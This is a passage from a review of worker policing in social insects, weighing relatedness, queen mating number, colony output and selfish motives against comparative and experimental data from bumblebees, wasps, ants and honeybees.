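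### More sisters at lower cost

Workers and the queen can also have conflicting interests in how many males the colony rears. If the queen mated once, workers are three times as related to their sisters as to their brothers, so they gain from a brood with more young queens. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. In the wood ant *Formica exsecta* and the Argentine ant, workers kill male larvae, which leaves more food for the rest of the brood, but some of the food already given to those larvae is wasted.

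Workers would waste fewer resources by destroying males as eggs than as larvae, but they seem unable to tell the sex of the queen's eggs. Worker-laid eggs, however, are always male, and Foster and Ratnieks modelled what happens if workers can recognise and eat them. In their standard case, workers lay half of the eggs and half of the queen's eggs are female, so only a quarter of the brood starts out female. The workers' ideal is 60%. To reach it without policing, they must kill male larvae amounting to 58% of the brood. If they eat the worker-laid eggs first, half of the remaining brood is female, and they need to kill only 17% of it as male larvae.

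The saving depends on what share of its investment in a dead larva the colony cannot recover. If nothing is lost, selection favors policing only when the queen has more than two mates, as usual. If 23% is lost, larva killing wastes 13% of output in a colony without policing and 4% in one with it. Under a singly mated queen, that difference just offsets the workers' closer relatedness to nephews than to brothers. Above 23%, selection favors policing for any number of mates. Foster and Ratnieks consider losses above 20% realistic, since carnivorous insects turn only about 45% of their food into new tissue.

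The saving shrinks if the food from dead males goes only to young queens, or if the queen lays mostly male eggs. Policing by wasps with low mating numbers inspired the model, but the paper's examples of male killing are all from ants. For wasps, it cites only broods with an excess of females, which could have other causes.

### Whether worker-laid eggs are worth rearing

Pirk and colleagues (2004), among others, have proposed that worker-laid eggs are less viable than queen-laid ones. Policing would then be a kind of hygiene that benefits the whole colony, raising output by freeing cells and food for better eggs.

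Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, compared how often queen-laid and worker-laid male eggs hatch in *Bombus terrestris*, a species whose queens mate once and whose workers eat most worker-laid eggs. They divided nine colonies with wire mesh, leaving the queen on one side, and incubated eggs from both sides in small wax wells. The person who counted the larvae did not know which side each egg came from. On average, 61% of the queens' male eggs (71 sampled) and 58% of the workers' (174 sampled) hatched.

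Hatching rates varied widely between colonies, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but a small difference would not be enough to favor policing. A bumblebee worker is one and a half times as related to a nephew as to a brother, so she gains by replacing a worker-laid egg with a queen-laid one only if the worker-laid egg is less than two thirds as likely to hatch. Its hatching rate would have to be below 41%. The idea has also been criticized in the honeybee, where workers who have lost their queen successfully rear males from worker-laid eggs.

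### Removing rivals

If the bumblebees' eggs are healthy, why do workers eat them? Zanette and colleagues watched ten colonies for a total of 133.5 hours, after workers had begun to lay. Workers laid 69% of the eggs. Queens and workers each ate about half of the eggs that were eaten. Only about 7% of worker-laid eggs escaped being eaten, and 9% of the adult males were workers' sons.

Many of the egg eaters were breeding or preparing to breed. Of 22 workers seen eating eggs, 17 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 other workers. This fits selfish policing, in which a worker removes a rival's egg to improve the chances of her own. If her son replaces a nephew, her relatedness to the male raised goes from 0.375 to 0.5, a gain of 0.125. Only workers who reproduce, or soon will, can gain in this way. In *T. unifasciatus*, too, the workers who attack new egg-layers tend to be those who become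 fertile once the queen has gone.

Selfishness does not explain everything the bumblebees did. Five of the 22 egg eaters had inactive ovaries, although Zanette and colleagues suggest that they may have been preparing to lay later. It is harder to explain why the workers left the queen's eggs alone, because replacing a brother with a son would gain a worker 0.25 in relatedness, twice as much as replacing a nephew.

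The queen probably marks her eggs and the wax cells around them. When the researchers moved eggs between cells and gave them to other colonies, workers destroyed all 24 worker-built cells with worker-laid eggs, but only 67% to 83% of the cells in which the egg, the wax or both came from a queen. Such a mark explains how workers recognise the queen's eggs, but not why they spare them. Relatedness alone would favour sparing the queen's eggs only if she were at least 1.5 times as productive of males as the workers, and during the study the workers laid more eggs than she did.

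Zanette and colleagues think higher colony output is not the reason bumblebee workers police, because an earlier experiment had found that worker reproduction reduces output little or not at all. Had the queen eaten the same number of eggs without the workers' help, about half of the surviving eggs would have been hers, instead of 87%. Under the small-change condition, gradual evolution across that gap would require output to rise by about 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment. A mutation of large effect might have needed a rise of only a few tenths of a percent, which an experiment could easily miss. Selfish policing is the better-supported explanation for the bumblebee, though it is incomplete.

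### Multiple mating and kin selection as separate causes

Olejarz and colleagues complain that biologists count policing under multiple mating as support for the relatedness theory, but attribute policing under single mating to something else, such as efficiency. The complaint is fair where nobody has measured the other benefit. It also helps to separate the claim that multiple mating causes policing from the claim that kin selection does, since the two are easily confused.

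Policing that raises output under a singly mated queen counts against the first claim only. The extra young are the policing worker's sisters, brothers and nephews. If she were unrelated to them and had no young of her own, a more productive colony would not help pass on her genes. Policing that shifts the brood towards females also counts against only the first claim, since workers gain from that shift only because they are so closely related to their sisters. In a clonal colony, every worker gets the full genetic benefit of any rise in output, because relatedness is as high as it can be.

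A bumblebee worker who eats a rival's egg to make room for her own gains through her son, which counts against calling policing either a product of kin selection or an alternative to it. Her relatedness to the rival reduces that gain. Measured in relatedness, she gains 0.5 if the two are unrelated, but only 0.125 if the egg she eats is a full sister's. Policing in a species whose queens mate once is therefore evidence about the effect of mating, but it is weak evidence about kin selection until someone works out who benefits.

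## Whether policing follows queen mating across species

If multiple mating leads workers to police, they should police more and have fewer sons in species whose queens mate with several males. Biologists tested this in two large comparisons of ants, bees and wasps, published in 2004 and 2006, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

For *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller collected genetic data on who produced the males in 50 species: 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. They used only colonies with a queen, and only species whose workers have ovaries. Workers produced between 0% and 85% of the males, depending on the species, but less than 10% in 36 of the species.

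In 43 of the 50 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness did not favour policing. Yet workers produced fewer than 10% of the males in 30 of those 43. By subtraction, the same was true of six of the other seven species, in which relatedness does favour policing, and that proportion is not very different.

Counting species in this way can mislead, because closely related species inherit many of the same traits and so are not independent tests. Hammond and Keller therefore compared neighbouring branches of the family tree. They tested whether workers' sons were more common in the branch where workers were more closely related to them, relative to queens' sons. They found no significant association (p = 0.13), and the trend was opposite to the one predicted. Colony size made no significant difference either. They concluded that relatedness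 could not be the general explanation.

In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks published a comparison of 109 species in *The American Naturalist*. Ratnieks gives the main results in the lecture slides.

| | Workers more closely related to the queen's sons | Workers not more closely related to the queen's sons |
|---|---|---|
| Species in which workers police | 7 of 7 | 7 of 34 |
| Species in which the queen polices | 0 of 4 | about nine in ten of 34 |
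| Average share of males that are workers' sons | 0.14% (15 species) | 14% (75 species) |

The effects of relatedness on worker policing and on male parentage remained highly significant when Wenseleers and Ratnieks controlled for shared ancestry among species. The table's columns divide species by relatedness, so a species with several related queens per colony can belong in the first column even if each queen mates once. Biologists often summarise the first row as policing in every multiply mated species and in a fifth of singly mated ones, which is therefore only roughly right.

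### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the later study had more species in which relatedness favours policing. Its analysis of male parentage included 15, against seven in the earlier study. In one analysis, Hammond and Keller divided species by whether workers were more closely related to the queen's sons or to other workers' sons. That analysis could use only the places in the family tree where the two kinds of species sit side by side, and the reported statistics imply there were three. Even a large effect would be hard to detect with three comparisons.

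The study's main analysis used the size of the difference in relatedness and the whole phylogenetic tree. It had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect, so its negative result deserves more weight. But it treated all changes in relatedness alike, whether or not they crossed the point at which workers become more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. If worker reproduction doesn't harm the colony, only changes that cross that point matter to the theory.

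Supporters of the relatedness explanation had recognised the shortage of independent cases. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001), in *Inclusive fitness theory*, pointed out that the contrast of honeybees with bumblebees and stingless bees is a single comparison, however many species it includes. Multiple mating and worker policing both arose early in the honeybee lineage, and the living species inherited them.

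The same caution applies to the seven out of seven. The slides give a probability of 0.00015 for the difference in worker policing, calculated from the raw counts with Fisher's exact test, which treats all 41 species as independent. Ratnieks's list of species with worker policing includes three honeybees, so the seven probably represent fewer than seven separate origins. The analysis that allowed for ancestry is stronger evidence.

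At least one of the 2004 figures was also wrong. In the German wasp, *Vespula germanica*, one of 12 nests had seemed to contain many workers' sons. Wenseleers and colleagues noticed that the workers in that nest were related by only 0.13, although daughters of one queen cannot average less than 0.25. The nest probably contained the offspring of two queens, and only one of its 40 males was definitely a worker's son. Hammond and Keller had overlooked this and used too high a figure for the share of the species' males that were workers' sons. With so few species in which relatedness favours policing, one such error could matter.

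*Worker policing in the german wasp Vespula germanica* (Bonckaert, Vuerinckx and colleagues, 2008), which Hammond and Keller co-wrote, later corrected the record. It put the effective mating number at 2.9, high enough for relatedness to favour policing. Workers laid an estimated 58% of the male eggs but produced only 0.44% of the adult males. Other workers killed their eggs, even though the eggs were as viable as the queen's.

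The two comparisons also used different data. Hammond and Keller analysed who produced the males, while Wenseleers and Ratnieks also analysed observations of policing. A shortage of workers' sons can mean that workers police, that the queen polices or that workers don't lay. As Olejarz and colleagues point out, inferring policing from male parentage requires assuming that workers try to lay. In two Asian hornets, *Vespa mandarinia* and *Vespa ducalis*, geneticists found no workers' sons, but dissections showed no workers with active ovaries either, so there may have been no worker-laid eggs to police.

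*Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of the Hammond and Keller study in the same journal, concluded that "worker-policing does not depend on relatedness", but Hammond and Keller's data could not establish that. In many of the species where workers' sons are unexpectedly rare, the queen, rather than other workers, may be eating the workers' eggs. Relatedness gives her a reason to do so however often she has mated.

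### What relatedness leaves unexplained

Workers produce 14% of the males, on average, in species where relatedness gives them no reason to police, compared with 0.14% in species where it does. This difference supports the relatedness explanation, but the low level of worker reproduction in the species without that reason does not, because queens there still produce 86% of the males. If relatedness to the males were the only influence, workers in those species would lay freely and leave one another's eggs alone.

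Relatedness therefore predicts how many males workers produce well on only one side of the threshold. When workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, workers' sons are almost absent. In the remaining species, the share of males that workers produce ranges from none to most. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation is unexplained. There is strong evidence that workers police in some of these species, such as the hornet, but in others, such as the fungus-growing lower attine ants, it is unclear whether the ants eat eggs at all.

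Hammond and Keller attribute the remaining variation mainly to differences in how much worker reproduction harms the colony. They found that workers produce similar shares of the males in closely related species, and argue that worker reproduction probably does similar harm in these species because they live in similar ways. This is weak evidence that harm to the colony explains the variation, since any inherited influence on worker reproduction would produce the same resemblance.

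### Wasps with one father and with several

Comparing close relatives leaves fewer other differences that could explain the result. The vespine wasps, which include hornets and yellowjackets, are especially useful because they have similar annual nests with a single queen, but their effective mating number ranges from 1 to 7. The following figures come from Wenseleers and colleagues, except for the German wasp's mating number, parentage and policing, which come from the 2008 study.

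| Species | Effective mating number | Males that are workers' sons | Who polices | Average colony size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 1.11 | 0% | Workers | 550 |
| Norwegian wasp (*Dolichovespula norwegica*) | 1.08 | 3% | Queen and workers | 59 |
| Tree wasp (*D. sylvestris*) | 1.15 | 10% | Queen and workers | 76 |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 1.50 | 11% | Queen and workers | 57 |
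| Common wasp (*V. vulgaris*) | 1.90 | 0% | Workers | 1,000 |
| German wasp (*V. germanica*) | 2.9 | 0.4% | Workers | 1,000 |
| Eastern yellowjacket (*V. maculifrons*) | 7.14 | 0% | Not known | 1,000 |

Wenseleers and colleagues studied the red wasp because its small colonies suggested that its queens might mate less often than those of other *Vespula* species. If so, its workers should police less and its queens perhaps more. The effective mating number was 1.50, the lowest recorded in the genus. About 9% of workers had active ovaries, and 11% of the males from 13 colonies were workers' sons.

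The researchers also filmed egg laying in two colonies for 48 hours each and followed the eggs for up to a day. Of 204 eggs laid by the queens, 199 survived, compared with nine of the 28 laid by workers. The queens removed 11 of the 19 worker-laid eggs that disappeared. In an earlier experiment with the common wasp, workers did all the policing, and none of the 120 worker-laid eggs lasted a day. Researchers had moved these eggs by hand, but 80 of 120 queen-laid eggs survived the same treatment, so handling cannot explain most of the difference.

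These results fit the prediction but support it less strongly than they appear to. At an effective mating number of 1.50, replacing a nephew with a brother lowers a worker's relatedness to the male by only 0.042. At the common wasp's 1.90, the replacement makes almost no difference to relatedness, so relatedness can hardly explain policing that destroys every worker-laid egg. The German wasp supports the prediction better, because its workers gain about 0.04 in relatedness.

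Colony size is another possible explanation. Queen policing works best in small colonies like the red wasp's, so workers may do the policing in large ones for reasons that have little to do with the number of fathers. Hammond and Keller found that colony size does not predict who produces the males, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because it doesn't show who removes the eggs.

Hornets fit the relatedness explanation worst. Genetic studies of *V. mandarinia*, *V. ducalis* and two subspecies of the European hornet found effective mating numbers between 1.00 and 1.13, and no workers' sons.

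Hornets also complicate the history of policing in these wasps, since they belong to the earliest branch of the vespine family tree. Hammond and Keller argue that the simplest explanation of the pattern is that the common ancestor already policed and *Dolichovespula* later lost or reduced the behaviour. If that ancestor's queens mated once, as hornet queens do, policing is older than multiple mating in these wasps, so multiple mating could not have started it, though it might have helped preserve it in *Vespula*.

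### Policing within a single species

A species in which some queens mate once and others several times allows a better controlled test. If workers could tell how many fathers their colony had, they would do best, other things being equal, to police only when there were more than two.

In 2000, Foster and Ratnieks reported evidence that workers of the saxon wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, adjust their policing to the queen's mating. Workers' sons made up 48% of the males in six British nests with a singly mated queen, but only 4% in three nests with a multiply mated queen. Genetic data from eggs and adults suggested that workers ate one another's eggs only in the nests with a multiply mated queen. For a decade this was the only evidence of such an adjustment within a single species.

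Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, repeated the test in Denmark. They collected 23 nests, 11 of which still had a queen, and measured how close each nest was to completion. In the nests with queens, workers laid an estimated 61–74% of the male eggs but produced only 33% of the males that reached the pupal stage. Queens or workers were therefore removing eggs, but a comparison of five of the nests shows that this policing did not depend on how often the queen had mated.

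| Effective mating number | Completeness of the nest | Males that were workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 64% | 0% |
| 2.75 | 63% | 4% |
| 1.00 | 89% | 50% |
| 1.60 | 88% | 42% |
| 2.95 | 100% | 64% |

Nests at the same stage had similar shares of workers' sons, regardless of the number of fathers. Male eggs laid by workers early in the season slow the growth of the workforce, so restraint and policing bring the greatest benefit then. Workers produced 57% of the males in the small cells of the upper comb but only 10% of those in the large cells below, where the queen may spend more time.

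The British study did not account for either influence, and with only nine nests, a chance difference in their stage could have produced the result. Bonckaert and colleagues had a 96% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the British one but found none, even after pooling the two sets of nests. A weaker effect could still exist, since a sample of 11 nests would miss a moderate correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. British and Danish wasps may also behave differently.

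Even if the British result was correct, it fit the theory poorly. Bonckaert and colleagues put the effective mating number in the multiply mated British nests at 1.74, and Wenseleers and colleagues list 1.99. At either value, workers are no more closely related to brothers than to nephews. The Danish nests offered a fairer test, because five of the 11 had values between 2.75 and 2.95.

Workers may be unable to tell how many fathers their nest has. Wasps recognise one another by waxy chemicals on the body surface, and Bonckaert and colleagues measured 56 of these chemicals or mixtures of them. The chemicals separated workers by father in six of the eight nests whose queens had mated with several males, but workers in nests with more fathers were not more chemically varied overall. European hornets do change their policing when the colony has no queen, which is easier to detect. Ratnieks and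 colleagues report that these colonies accept worker-laid eggs and reject queen-laid ones.

If workers lack this information, selection can adjust policing only to the population's average mating number, and comparing nests within a species will show no link between relatedness and policing even if the relatedness explanation is right. The red wasp fits this account. The share of males that were workers' sons did not vary with relatedness between nests, and the two filmed colonies behaved alike despite effective mating numbers of 3.03 and 1.72.

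The explanation that workers cannot assess relatedness is less convincing in ants. In *Leptothorax acervorum*, *Formica exsecta* and *Myrmica tahoensis*, colonies vary their sex ratio as relatedness predicts, so workers apparently can assess it. Yet Hammond and Keller report that who produces the males in these species does not follow relatedness.

### Whether an exception would count against the theory

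Olejarz and colleagues complain that biologists count policing as support for the relatedness explanation in species whose queens mate with several males, but find other reasons for it in species whose queens mate with only one. If they are right, neither result does much to test that explanation.

The 2008 German wasp study, which Olejarz and colleagues quote as an example, also contains the usual reply, that a multiply mated species without effective policing would be "a much bigger challenge to the theory" than policing under single mating. This reply is limited but sound, because the theory allows for other reasons to police. Policing by hornets is therefore compatible with the theory, whereas a honeybee that let workers' eggs survive would not seem to be.

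But biologists could explain away that kind of exception too. In Ratnieks's 1988 model, policing can fail to spread under triple mating if it lowers colony output, though Ratnieks thought this unlikely in practice. By the calculation in the previous section, if the queen initially produces half of the males, complete policing cannot evolve gradually when it lowers output by more than about 3% with three mates, or 10% with ten. A 3% loss could easily go unnoticed, so an exception with three mates would prove little. An exception with ten mates would be much harder to explain away if someone had measured the loss. Biologists would also have to check that the workers were laying eggs and that the queen could replace the eggs destroyed.

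The prediction has also had few chances to fail. If workers policed in only two thirds of the species where relatedness favours it, there would still be about a 6% chance that all seven species in an independent sample would police. The chance would be higher if some of them had inherited the behaviour from a shared ancestor.

The German wasp looked like a possible exception for a while, but biologists dealt with it by collecting better data rather than by adding another explanation, which counts in the theory's favour. Apparent confirmations need as much checking as apparent exceptions, because the saxon wasp result, which seemed to confirm the theory, stood for eleven years before a larger study failed to reproduce it.

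The 2006 comparison answers the complaint better because it makes no exceptions for any species. All seven species in which workers police without a relatedness benefit count against the predicted association. The theory passed this test but could have failed it. If workers had policed in two thirds of the 34 species without a relatedness benefit, instead of a fifth, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant, even with policing in all seven species of the other group.

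Hammond and Keller raise the related worry that biologists first looked for policing where theory predicted it. This would explain why the early discoveries were mostly in multiply mated bees and wasps. It less easily explains the later result, since relatedness did not favour worker policing in 34 of the 41 species with data on it. The genetic data on male parentage do not depend on anyone having watched for policing.

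The complaint still applies to individual species. The comparison shows that policing is more common where relatedness favours it, but it cannot show why hornets police, or that relatedness is the whole reason in any one multiply mated species. How workers police can help with the second problem. If they police to get egg-layers back to work, they should attack the layers, but if they police to change whose sons the colony rears, they need only eat the eggs. *Workers of Acromyrmex echinatior leafcutter ants police worker-laid eggs* found that these ants destroy the eggs but do not attack the workers that lay them. This counts against recovered labour as the immediate benefit, though the colony might still gain in other ways, such as by recycling the food in the eggs.

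## How relatedness and policing each change whether workers lay eggs

Workers who eat other workers' eggs make laying less rewarding but don't prevent it, so whether a worker stops laying depends on the drawbacks of laying. In Frank's model there are none, and workers keep laying however many eggs the police eat. Real egg-layers neglect their other work. For example, in queenless nests of the prairie yellowjacket, a wasp, observers never saw laying workers forage and rarely saw them feed larvae. In *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, Wenseleers and colleagues added this drawback to the model and calculated how many workers should lay with and without policing.

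### The balance between sons and labour

Suppose that every worker either works or lays eggs, and that a colony's output falls in proportion to the share of workers who lay. In a large colony without policing, thousands of workers can lay far more male eggs than one queen, so nearly all the males are workers' sons. A worker who switches from working to laying then lowers the colony's output but has sons among the males it raises.

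- Some of her own sons replace nephews. If the colony has *e* egg-layers, her sons make up about 1/*e* of the males. A son counts 1 here and a nephew counts *r*, the relatedness between workers, so she gains (1/*e*)(1 − *r*).
- The colony loses her labour. If *w* workers are still working, output falls by 1/*w*, and the colony rears fewer young queens and fewer males. Both are related to her by *r* on this scale, so she loses (1/*w*)(2*r*).

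As more workers lay, each layer's share of the males shrinks and each remaining worker's labour matters more. The gain and the loss are equal when the share of workers who lay is

e/(e + w) = (1 − r)/(1 + r).

The number of laying workers is balanced when no worker can do better by starting or stopping laying. In a colony of 1,000 full sisters, where *r* is 0.75, this happens at 143 layers. In a colony of the same size whose workers have ten fathers, it happens at 538. If only 143 workers laid in that colony, another worker would gain about seven times as much as she lost by starting to lay.

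| Effective mating number (n) | Relatedness between workers | Expected share laying, with a queen | Expected share laying, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 54% | 70% |

Ratnieks and Wenseleers call the restraint that remains in these colonies voluntary altruism, because nobody enforces it. In a colony with a queen, nearly half the workers are expected to refrain from laying eggs even if the workers have ten different fathers. Kinship alone therefore produces considerable restraint, but much less than honeybees show.

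### Why a son counts 1

A worker's son usually counts 0.5, which is his regression relatedness of 1 multiplied by a male's usual reproductive value of 1/2.

A male has half the reproductive value of a female when the queen produces all the males. He passes genes to his daughters but not to any males in the next generation, because the queen's sons have no father. If workers produce all the males, his worker daughters have sons, so his genes reach both sexes, as his mate's do, and his reproductive value equals a female's. In general, a male's reproductive value relative to a female's is 1/(2 − ψ), where ψ is the proportion of males in the population that are workers' sons.

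Without policing, ψ is close to 1 in large colonies, so a son has a weight of 1 and a nephew a weight of *r*. Weights of 0.5 and *r*/2 would give 10%, 25% and 44% rather than 14%, 33% and 54%.

### Colonies without a queen

A colony that has lost its queen can rear only males. When a worker stops working, the colony therefore rears fewer of her nephews but no fewer young queens, and her loss falls from 2*r*/*w* to *r*/*w*. The expected share of layers rises to 1 − *r*, as in the last column of the table.

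Many workers lay eggs after their colony loses its queen. The share with active ovaries rises to 36% in the honeybee and 25% in the common wasp, far more than the colony needs. A laying honeybee worker produces about ten eggs a day, so five could supply a colony that rears 50 males a day. Cells in queenless honeybee and wasp colonies often contain several eggs, although only one male can grow up in each.

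Ratnieks and Wenseleers put the honeybee figure at about 40%, which should be compared with the 70% expected in a colony without a queen. They call it close to the expected 54%, but that is the expectation for a colony with a queen. The common wasp also falls short of its expected share, which is about 50%. Queenless workers therefore lay less than the simple model implies.

Egg-laying may do more harm than the simple model assumes. Wenseleers and colleagues also let output fall as (1 − *z*)<sup>k</sup>, where *z* is the share of workers who lay and a higher *k* means a steeper fall. In the simple model, *k* = 1. A *k* of about 3 would explain the common wasp's 25%, and 3.5 would explain the honeybee's 40%. With *k* = 3.5, the expected share of layers in an unpoliced honeybee colony with a queen drops from 54% to 25%.

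Only 0.01% to 0.1% of honeybee workers actually lay eggs when a queen is present. Without policing, the expected share would fall to 0.1% only if *k* exceeded 1,000. One laying worker in a thousand would then reduce the colony's output by more than two thirds, which is implausible. Something else must be keeping honeybee workers from laying.

Two problems weaken the model's best match with data, which comes from the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*. Queens of this species mate once, and 14% of workers lay when the queen is present and 25% when she is gone. Wenseleers and colleagues point out that the model predicts exactly these values if policing is rare or absent. But Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that the queen kills up to 70% of worker-laid eggs. The formula also assumes large colonies, and *Polistes* colonies are small.

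### What policing does to the balance

Policing removes a worker's eggs and so reduces what she gains by laying, but the colony still loses the work she would have done instead. If policing removes enough eggs, a worker does better by not laying. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call this response acquiescence. Workers need not calculate this or experience losing eggs, because selection over many generations favours those that do not activate their ovaries while a queen is present.

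The condition for complete restraint comes from asking whether the first worker to lay would gain. Let *n* now stand for the number of workers, *q* for the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays, and *S* for the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to the queen's. The worker replaces a fraction *S*/*q* of the queen's sons with her own, and output falls by 1/*n*. All other males are the queen's sons, so a worker's son counts 0.5 again and a brother 0.25. She gains by laying only if

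(S/q)(0.5 − 0.25) > (1/n)(0.25 + r).

For the honeybee, Wenseleers and colleagues use 35,000 workers, a relatedness of 0.3 and a queen who lays male eggs 25 times as fast as a laying worker.

| Worker-laid eggs that police destroy | Gain to the first layer | Loss to the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.000016 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.000016 |
| 99.9% | 0.00001 | 0.000016 |

Without policing, the first worker to lay eggs gains over 600 times as much as she loses. If police destroy 99% of her eggs, she still gains about six times as much as she loses. She breaks even at 99.84%, and above that she loses more than she gains.

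Policing can be slightly less strict in smaller colonies, where each worker's labour matters more. The threshold is 97.7% for a European hornet colony with 400 workers, a relatedness of 0.67 and a queen who lays eggs 2.5 times as fast as a worker. It is about 97.5% for the common wasp, with 3,000 workers.

### Whether honeybee policing is strict enough

Visscher's estimates imply that honeybee policing falls short of the threshold. If workers lay 7% of the male eggs but produce only 0.1% of the adult males, their eggs are about 1.3% as likely to survive as the queen's, so police destroy about 98.7% of them. At that rate, the first worker to lay would gain roughly eight times what she lost. Even if workers lay 14% of the male eggs, the top of Visscher's range, police destroy 99.4% of them, which is still below the threshold.

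The share of workers expected to lay hardly falls until policing is almost perfect. With the honeybee figures above, about 50% of workers should still lay when police destroy 98% of their eggs, and about 47% when they destroy 99%. If half of 35,000 workers laid and only 1% of their eggs survived, they would still have as many surviving eggs as 175 unpoliced layers, seven times the queen's output. Workers would compete mainly with one another, so policing would reduce the number of eggs each layer had surviving without much changing that worker's share of the males.

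The model therefore shows that policing can make not laying a worker's best choice, but it does not explain why so few honeybee workers lay. Either policing is stricter than Visscher's figures suggest, or laying has drawbacks for a worker beyond the lost labour. The model includes only egg eating, although honeybees also attack workers with active ovaries. Nobody knows how much these attacks reduce laying. In the model, policing also stays equally strict however many workers lay, which is unlikely if half the colony is laying.

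The common wasp fits better. Workers destroyed all 120 worker-laid eggs in the experiment described earlier, which is compatible with policing above the 97.5% threshold. Only about 1% of workers have active ovaries.

### Laying and policing in ten species

If policing discourages laying, fewer workers should lay in species where police destroy more of their eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, a 2006 paper in *Nature*, using data from the honeybee and nine wasps of the family Vespidae, which includes paper wasps, hornets and yellowjackets. They examined how the share of workers who lay varies across species with the effectiveness of policing and the relatedness between workers. They also looked at colonies without a queen, where policing is absent.

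Ratnieks and Wenseleers summarise three results in their later review. Fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing. When a queen was present, more workers laid in species where workers were more closely related. When the queen was gone, fewer workers laid in species with closer kin. Milius reported in *Tough policing deters cheating in insects* that the researchers concluded policing does more than relatedness to keep workers from laying in these species.

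The second result seems to conflict with Hamilton's rule, which implies that more closely related workers should show more restraint in laying eggs. But closely related workers also tend to police less effectively, so comparing colonies with a queen mixes the effects of relatedness and policing. When the queen is removed, policing stops, and more closely related workers do show more restraint.

In their red wasp study, Wenseleers and colleagues tabulated the share of workers with active ovaries in several wasp species. They counted ovaries as active if at least one egg was more than half the size of a mature egg. The table below compares these figures, and the usual estimate for the honeybee, with the shares expected without policing. The relatedness values for the wasps are based on the mating numbers in the same study, which gave 2.35 for the German wasp, lower than the later figure of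 2.9.

| Species | Relatedness between workers | Expected share laying without policing | Share with active ovaries when a queen is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 17% | 8% |
| European hornet | 0.70 | 18% | 2% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 19% | 9% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 26% | 9% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 32% | 1% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 37% | 0.6% |
| Eastern yellowjacket | 0.32 | 51% | 2% |
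| Honeybee | 0.30 | 54% | 0.01–0.1% |

The expected share roughly triples from the top of the table to the bottom, while the actual share falls. The formula's estimate is slightly too high for the smallest colonies, where workers compete more with the queen, but the error is too small to affect this comparison.

The hornet is the most informative species in the table because its workers are about as closely related as Norwegian wasp and tree wasp workers, yet only a quarter as many have active ovaries. Efficient policing by hornet workers can explain that difference, but relatedness cannot. Hornet colonies are also larger, though in the model a larger colony should have more egg-laying workers at a given strictness of policing.

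### What the comparison can show about cause

Ten species is a small sample, and nine of them belong to one family, so they share many inherited traits. The tenth, the honeybee, is extreme in mating, colony size and policing at once. A correlation among these species could reflect any of the ways they differ.

Infrequent laying could also make policing more effective, rather than result from it. When few workers lay, the police have fewer eggs to find and may destroy a larger share of them. Species in which something else keeps most workers from laying would then appear to have especially effective policing.

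Measurements of policing have weaknesses too. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, point out that most studies introduced laying workers or their eggs from queenless colonies. Police may treat these differently from the few eggs that workers lay in a colony with a queen. The red wasp study avoided this problem by filming colonies that still had their queen, where the eggs came from the colony's own workers. But the researchers still disturbed the wasps by moving the nests into observation boxes and taking out the comb once an hour to check the eggs.

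Colonies that lose their queen provide better evidence, because they can be compared with colonies of the same species that still have one. In the honeybee, the share of workers that lay eggs rises from at most 0.1% to about 40% when the queen is lost. Part of this increase occurs because the colony no longer rears young queens, so lost labour does less harm. But in the simple model, this raises the expected share only from 54% to 70%. Most of the increase must have another cause, and the end of policing is the obvious candidate.

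The queen's scent may also affect whether workers lay eggs. Biologists long debated whether it suppresses workers' ovaries or only signals her presence. Wenseleers and colleagues favour the second view because workers lay more when laying benefits them more. A queen's death ends both the scent and the policing, so observing workers after she dies cannot separate the two effects. Removing the policing but leaving the queen in place would not be enough either, because workers that evolved not to lay in her presence might still not lay.

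Workers that evade policing provide independent evidence that egg survival affects whether workers lay. Some Cape honeybee workers enter colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs that the host workers do not remove, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. In two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, workers lay in unrelated queenless colonies, where policing has stopped. In "anarchistic" lines of the ordinary honeybee, workers lay eggs while the queen is present, and those eggs survive.

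### Larvae that become queens

Female larvae face a similar choice, since a larva that becomes a queen can have many more offspring than one that becomes a worker. In bees that found new colonies by swarming, the share that should become queens if nothing stopped them is

(1 − r(sisters))/(1 + r(males)).

Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if female larvae controlled whether they became queens or workers, 20% would become queens in a colony whose queen had one mate and 56% in a colony whose queen had ten, assuming all males are the queen's sons. Only about 0.01% of female honeybee larvae become queens, because adult workers give most larvae too little food to do so.

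Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* rear queens and workers in identical sealed cells, so adults cannot control a larva's fate through food. Their queens mate once. Estimates of the share of females that become queens range from 5% to about 20%. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and workers kill the rest.

That killing does not discourage larvae from becoming queens, because all the queens come from the same kind of cell and face the same risk. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, normal queens grow in large royal cells, but some larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens. Workers selectively kill dwarf queens, leaving them about 5% as likely to survive as normal queens, according to Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks. Only 0.6% of females in worker cells become dwarf queens, but there are so many worker cells that dwarf queens still make up 86% of the queens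 reared. Dwarf queens also lay fewer eggs, so selective killing may not be the only reason so few females become dwarf queens.

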